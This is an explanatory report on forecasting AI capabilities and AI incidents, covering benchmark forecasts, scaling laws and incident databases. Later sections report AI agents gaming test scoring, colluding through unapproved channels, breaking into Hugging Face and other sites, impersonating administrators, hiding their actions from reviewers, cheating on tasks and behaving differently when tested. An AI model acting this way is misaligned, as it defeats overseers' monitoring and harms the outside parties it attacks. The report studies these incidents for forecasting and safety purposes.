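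*Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, a September 2026 review, argues that artificial intelligence makes it scientifically plausible to anticipate outbreaks instead of just detecting them. Its examples include PandemicLLM, a language model that forecasts trends in hospital admissions one to three weeks ahead, and deep-learning systems that forecast outbreaks of endemic diseases up to 100 weeks ahead. These tools are useful, but they forecast diseases that are already circulating.

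Detecting an outbreak early helps even if nobody predicted it. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier leaves health workers about one-seventh as many infected people to find.

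## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with what happened

Forecasting AI capabilities involves both propagation and onset. The best AI systems have improved for years along fairly steady trends, which a forecaster can extend much as Farmer and Lafond extended the falling cost of solar panels. People also want to forecast onsets, such as when an AI system will first settle a famous open question in mathematics. Since late 2024, several groups of forecasters have made numerical forecasts of both, and many can now be scored because their deadlines have passed.

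### What the trends measure

The oldest method relies on scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, and researchers call its average error the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, found that the loss $L$ falls smoothly as the amount of computation used in training, $C$, grows:

$$L\propto C^{-0.05}$$

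Training a model with ten times the computation cuts its loss by about 11%. Companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, so forecasters can estimate $C$, and therefore the loss, before a model is trained. However, they can't tell from the loss which tasks the model will be able to do. Since late 2024, much of the progress has also come from a different kind of training, which the 2020 formula doesn't cover. In this training, models generate long chains of reasoning and are rewarded for correct answers.

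METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures abilities more directly. It gives models tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, explain the calculation. If a task takes an expert time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the chance that the model succeeds is

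$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ from the model's results. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta$ = 0.86, a model would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its current estimate, quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), is that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. Over two years, the horizon would grow about elevenfold at the slower rate and fiftyfold at the faster one.

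METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even an expanded set as nearly saturated. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, after correcting an error that had put it at 14.5. Several later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have no published horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

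Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), so a harder one can take over when an old one becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ now stands for the model's capability, $D_b$ for the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ for how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks places all the models on one scale.

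The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers gave the method no dates, so it did not assume a steady trend. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, and 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. But a single number does not show how a model's performance varies across tasks. Claude models did better than their capability implied on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

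### How steady progress can look like a jump

Under this formula, steady gains in capability produce uneven gains in scores. Suppose a benchmark has $\alpha$ = 4 and the best models improve by half a unit a year. Their scores in successive years could be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would give 22% in the third year.

Forecasters usually see only the flat start of a new benchmark's curve, which shows little about later progress, just as early sales of a new product show little about the size of its market. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would underestimate how fast models improve.

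Long tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model is equally likely to succeed at each step, and one mistake makes the task fail.

| Success on each step | Success on the 50-step task | Number of steps the model can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% still leaves the model failing nearly every time, but cutting it to 1% makes the model succeed more often than not. The last column grows in inverse proportion to the error rate, which helps to explain why time horizons follow a smoother trend than scores on any one long task. Small misjudgements also matter, since a forecaster who expected 98% success on each step when the truth was 99% would predict 36% on the whole task instead of 60%. The example exaggerates the problem because real systems can notice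 and fix some of their mistakes, though few people would consider a program or proof finished if one step was wrong.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, used the term for abilities that are absent in small models but present in large ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one example, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on arithmetic problems, but a version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) did much better.

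Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring caused most of the apparent jumps. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score behaves as it does in the 50-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores improved smoothly. On one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two harsh scoring rules.

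Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with gradual scoring, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular level. That year Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial way to predict such jumps. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without the extra training. This gives some warning of an onset, but a researcher has to choose the task first.

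Schaeffer and colleagues' result helps forecasters who can measure skill on each step of a task, but it is less reassuring when only the finished task matters. An attacker who needs 50 steps to break into a bank gets nothing from completing 45 of them, so steady gains in skill on each step could still make such break-ins possible quite suddenly.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how the best AI systems would score on five benchmarks by the end of the year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey, and Epoch AI analysed the results. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, with a score of 1 matching human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing faults in real software, Cybench on hacking competition tasks, OSWorld on simple computer use, and FrontierMath on very hard mathematics problems.

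| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, considering how far the scores moved in a year. A forecast of no change would have missed every result badly.

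Many of the forecasters already knew about the biggest surprise when they answered. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 forecasters, of whom 275 answered after that announcement. Those two-thirds only had to predict how far the score would rise from 24%. If they got that right, it shows they could forecast growth after the jump, but not that they could have foreseen the jump itself.

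The leap may have been smaller than it looked. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or a different subset of the problems in its own test. One fair way to compare gains in percentage scores is by the odds of solving a problem. Going from 2% to 24% multiplies the odds by about 15, while going from 24% to 40.7% only doubles them. If o3's real score was 10%, the odds rose about fivefold with o3 and then sixfold during the rest of the year, which looks much more like steady progress.

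The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Judging by the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks some did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for the rating for acting autonomously, and both rose. Forecasters gave a 30% chance of a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also rose. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but they underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training. Three outcomes are too few to judge whether the probabilities were right.

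The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But respondents who expected such machines sooner did not forecast the benchmarks any better than those who expected them later.

### Forecasts for 2026

A broader panel was much less accurate. Since June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists every month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. The best score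 had already reached 94% by September 2026.

The writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member, scored his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, and had predicted that it would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

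The 2025 FrontierMath score of 40.7% is from the old version of the benchmark, and the 2026 score of 94% is from a corrected version. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors of some kind in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI corrected most of these problems and removed a few.

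If a third of the old answers were wrong, and models got no credit on those problems, then models that scored 40.7% overall had solved about 61% of the problems with correct answers. The improvement to 94% was therefore probably much smaller than it appears. A perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67% on the old version, so the experts' forecast of 75% by 2030 may have been impossible to reach without the correction.

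Todd's forecast was still wrong after the correction, because the score on the version he was forecasting had already passed 32% by the end of 2025, a year before his date. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to treat its own models' scores with some caution.

The panel underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

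Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would have required the time horizon to double about every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the long-run rate since 2019. Todd predicted about six hours, in line with the rate since 2023. The experts' longer-range forecasts implied slower growth than either. They expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time in 2030. Even if they meant January 2030, the horizon would have to double only about every 18 months. At the rate since 2023, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

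Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the scenario's main writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd concluded that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. These leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming, so their success in a fast period doesn't show that they would have recognised a slow one.

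Some forecasts of particular tasks held up better. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) listed five tasks that its author thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a child and solving the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game. It had arguably done only one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

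The author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and the August count was consistent with that. Her forecasts were wrong mainly in mathematics.

### The mathematics case

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open math problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024 the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve such a problem in about 2054. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

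In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that earlier that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven that year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. With so many people making predictions, one correct guess is weak evidence that he had a method.

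One in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen, so a single one happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But the researchers' median forecast for solving a Millennium problem was 2054, which is a chance of about 2.3% a year if spread evenly over the years. That is 0.2% a month, the same as the rate at which wars begin in countries that have been at peace for ten years. The researchers were in effect treating the solution as a rare event with a low, steady chance, while the ability it depended on was growing several-fold a year.

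Signs of this growth appeared in July 2026, when several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad after all of them had failed the hardest problem the year before. By mid-August, AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open research questions. These results suggested, a few weeks ahead, that something larger might be coming, but not which problem AI would solve or in which month. Like the genetic data on new COVID-19 variants, they came from measuring the cause directly.

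Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He underestimated how quickly FrontierMath scores would rise, which was a mistake about a growth rate. He also thought there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas, in which case high scores wouldn't lead quickly to discoveries. This second mistake was about an onset, because it concerned how much skill a system needs before it can do something for the first time. A benchmark of problems with known answers can't measure that, even if its scores follow a clear trend.

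### Missed starts and misjudged growth

The two kinds of error are connected because an error in the growth rate becomes an error in the date when a threshold is reached, if its location is known. The 80% horizon needs about 2.4 doublings to grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours, which takes ten months at the rate since 2023 and 17 months at the rate since 2019. The LEAP forecasts for time horizons went wrong this way, and probably many of those for FrontierMath did too.

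The growth rate changed, though, which is a turning point. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the earlier trend. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that it would speed up further. Epidemic forecasters made similar errors during a rising wave, when most teams expected too few cases.

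Ge and colleagues, by contrast, thought in February 2026 that growth might soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, up to November 2025, and found that growth had been fastest in June 2025. The S-curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. They chose the S-curve that minimised the error in minutes, which is also how they measured error in the comparison, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon.

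Later measurements contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. METR had put the best model's horizon at about an hour and a half in April 2025 and two and a quarter hours in August, so a midpoint between those values implies a ceiling of three to four and a half hours. METR's later estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is far above that, even allowing for a change in METR's set of tasks that January.

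Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon depends on the product of several technologies, such as the basic language model and training in reasoning. Each technology follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, a newer one takes over, and their product can grow exponentially for years. If the model is right, a smooth trend depends on new techniques arriving in time, and the onset of each one can't be predicted from the trend. Extending the curve assumes that breakthroughs will keep happening about as often as before. That was a good assumption between 2019 and 2026, but we can't tell from the data when it will fail.

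In November 2026, AI appeared to be speeding up progress at Anthropic more than the AI Futures Project had expected. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up at least this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

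They now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the earliest of their individual forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The revision was abrupt because AI capability affects its own growth. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up more, somewhat as each event in a Hawkes process raises the rate of later events.

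Most of the new dates from simple extrapolations fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also took their existing computer model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. That date deserves less weight because the model had given a speed-up of this size a very low probability, so only its most extreme settings produced matching futures. If the speed-up happened for a reason that the model leaves out, those settings could give wrong predictions about what comes next. The group looked for an explanation of the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

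The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. This was one of several revisions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one of the group's forecasts of fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the method behind such forecasts, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would count as full automation.

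Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. They also complain that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking calibration. The scores from 2025 and 2026 help a little, but many of the misses share a cause. Someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will guess too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so ten such misses may all come from one mistake.

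### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on the same questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports likely parity as of July 2026. In a separate tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which ran from January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Metaculus (2026) reports that ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

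Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some ForecastBench questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases and are unlike the new situations that clients ask about. It also says nobody has tested whether the leading systems do more than copy betting markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection matters here because a system that relies on markets and long records will have least to go on before an unprecedented event.

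So far AI forecasters have been no better than people at predicting AI. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress every year, and calls AI an anomaly because forecasting techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail there. Some experts doubt there is anything to explain. One possible reason for the failure is that good forecasters start from base rates and expect unusual growth to slow down. This works for most questions about politics and economics, but it would have given poor forecasts of AI since 2024. If that is the reason, combining AI and human forecasts would not help much, because both would be wrong in the same direction.

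About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts state what will follow if some event happens. Experts there think the systems still trail the best superforecasters but expect gradual improvement. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times to compare a forecast of that decision's effects with the results.

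## Incident reports and counts: can AI incidents be forecast?

Most published figures on AI incidents come from two collections of incident reports. These reports leave out the uses that went well, so they don't show how often AI systems fail, unlike a benchmark, which records every attempt a model makes.

### Two ways of counting

Contributors send news stories and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports of the same event into one numbered incident. An incident can be a harm or a near miss, and it can be alleged rather than confirmed. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), by spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November.

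The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then labels each event as an incident if AI led to harm, or as a hazard if it could plausibly do so. The total was about 17,629 in the OECD's mid-September 2026 count and about 18,935 in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 10 November. That is roughly 23 new entries a day, while the AI Incident Database adds about two.

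Much of the difference comes from what the OECD's software accepts as an entry, since each entry adds one to the total. The entries for 9 and 10 November include a man's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. They also include Norway's limits on new data centres and a German official's warning that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, both labelled as hazards.

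### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents}=\text{uses}\times\text{harm per use}\times\text{share of harms recorded}$$

If AI use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of incidents recorded rises by a third, the count doubles even though each use has become safer. Incident databases measure only the product of these three factors.

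The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it was a year ago. The table shows how many entries the database added, based on the incident numbers in its roundups.

| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 |

These are the dates when editors created the entries, and the events may be much older. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives both the entry dates and the event dates for the May to July batch. Of its first 119 dated entries, only 41 concern events in those three months. Another 47 concern events from before 2026, including one from 2020.

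The mix of incidents in the batch also depends on where editors looked. At least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who writes the roundups, had noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched older local press coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Many failures never reach either database. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents misbehaving, for example by deleting files. Nobody has verified the complaints. An AI system judged that 41% described no real damage and rated 121 as severe.

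Epidemiologists have similar trouble with case counts, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies two of their methods. It estimates how long incidents take to reach the database and adds an estimate of the recent ones that are probably still missing. It also uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. The second correction could hide a real increase in risk, because people also search more when harm is increasing.

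Another option is to divide incident counts by something that tracks the growth of AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That suggests incidents aren't growing faster than interest in AI, but the number of articles about AI is a poor substitute for how often people use AI.

### Forecasts of the totals

Forecasting accidents is routine in other safety-critical fields, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), but the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Aviation regulators, for example, have the advantage of knowing how many flights there were.

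A team at an AI forecasting hackathon produced one of the few back-tested forecasts of AI incident counts. The team fitted a growth curve to yearly totals from the AI Incident Database and forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple baseline that extended recent growth.

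The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The team had also put a bend in the curve at 2021 after seeing that incidents rose faster from then on, which a forecaster in 2021 could not have known. It adjusted the width of its ranges until all three years fell inside them, so their perfect coverage doesn't show that the ranges are reliable. The target is also uncertain, since the team's data had 215 incidents for 2024, but Mantic's *Will there be an AI loss of control*, a prediction-market question, gives 233.

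The model forecasts between 1,250 and 2,500 recorded incidents in 2030. Its rules prevent the yearly total from falling, so it could not predict a turning point.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects the OECD monitor's count of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor now adds about 700 a month. By 2030, that rises to more than 2,500 a month in the worst case, while strong regulation brings it below its 2024 level in the best case. Almost any outcome would fit between the two scenarios, and neither has a probability attached.

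People have made live forecasts of AI incident totals, but nobody seems to have published a score for one. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open predicted how many AI incidents and hazards in health care the OECD would record from February to May 2026 (*How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). That question has a clear answer and a long run of past counts, so a forecaster can do reasonably well by extending the series, but a new kind of incident has no past counts to extend.

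### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a powerful unreleased one. The AI agents in these tests were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and they had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered an unapproved way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

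Most of those agents were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. They assumed that the scoring included a check on how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The incident began on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message asking for help. Other agents found it, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. Traffic peaked on 11 July. As in a Hawkes process, each message made others more likely. Someone watching the messages on 9 July could have forecast that activity would grow, though probably not that it would end in an attack on another company.

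The vulnerabilities had built up over months. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that attempts at elaborate cheating had become more common during training and that training had reinforced them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, yet the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests.

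There were early signs too. The first unapproved message between agents dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed similar activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is a back-test on one event, using monitors the company had improved with what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters to the people who have to respond to the alarms.

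METR's evidence also has limits. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, and the investigators spent only six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of those transcripts, the agents under test had disguised what they were doing.

Even the date of the first such incident is uncertain. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, impersonating an administrator from 26 May. The public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website, but the OECD's monitor lists this under 10 November because of later news about a planned regulator. The onset was in May, June or July, depending on how serious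 an event must be to count as an incident, much as the start date of the war in Eritrea depends on how many deaths are required to count as a war.

### What people had expected

The general idea was familiar. OpenAI's account describes an agent from about ten years earlier that was supposed to race a boat but learned to circle and collect the same targets for points. In 2024, OpenAI reported that when its o1 model was given a hacking task with a broken target, it used a fault in the test's set-up to get the answer.

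Some warnings were more specific. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a safety team finds in January 2027 that its company's newest system could hack into other computers and run copies of itself there undetected. That date is within about six months of the real break-in, but the scenario did not predict that the system would use this ability. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR published a risk report, quoted in Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*, that warned about "rogue deployments", meaning AI agents that run without their developer's permission. METR expected these to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months", but named no company, target or date.

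Forecasting sites asked about related events. In January 2026 the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 15% chance that a state would use AI in a cyberattack that seriously disrupted a large country's infrastructure before July. Mantic asked whether an AI system outside human control would cause at least $100 million of damage in 2026. Neither question covered a company's AI agents attacking another company during a test to improve their scores.

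After the break-in, Hugging Face said it matched a scenario that the industry had been forecasting, Cyber Daily reported. The industry had forecast this type of event, but the details surprised even a professional AI forecaster. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists what she had wrong when she began investigating for METR, after the news was public. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately and wanted to steal answers, not a thousand agents working together, or agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

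Cotra now thinks that by early 2027 the best AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Her forecast is hard to score because agents could have the ability without using it, or use it without anyone noticing.

Forecasting more incidents of the same kind is easier. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that it expected them to become more common. In October, agents run by an outside safety-testing firm probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). Including the wiki, the Australian website, Hugging Face and a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, there were at least five public cases from May to October. At that average rate, and if the cases were independent, the chance of at least one more in the following three months would be about 92%. The true figure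 could be lower, because companies have tightened their controls since July, or higher, because some cases take months to become public.

### From test runs to real use

Safety tests can show how vulnerable a system is before an incident occurs. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating rates for its 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

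The UK institute AISI tested models for cheating on hacking tasks and found it in every one. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of about 9% to 14%, based on 475 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the July break-in, cheated in 12.6% of its runs. A high cheating rate, like a credit boom, is a good reason to expect trouble but doesn't indicate when it will come.

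An average can also hide where the risk lies. Gray Swan's figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. A customer who used the model only for that kind of work would see it cheat 20% of the time.

A test with no failures at all still leaves room for many. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

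$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Test runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure, and would then fail about 100 times in a million uses.

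The rule assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use. If they aren't, the limit can be far too low. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A test with no such attempts under those conditions therefore gives little assurance about the same model in a laboratory without them. If the rates differ by a factor of 100, a limit of 0.3% with ChatGPT's setup is compatible with a rate of 30% without it.

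Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or might just show that awareness less.

The rule also assumes that runs are independent, and they are not when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it.

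Suppose an agent working alone cheats once in 10,000 runs, and a company uses such agents a million times in groups of 256. About 99 of the 3,900 groups would contain an agent that started cheating on its own. If the cheating then spread to half the agents in each of those groups, there would be about 12,600 cases instead of 100. The agent would probably have completed a test of 1,000 runs alone without cheating. From that result, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3,000 cases in a million runs, about a quarter of the number that occurred in groups.

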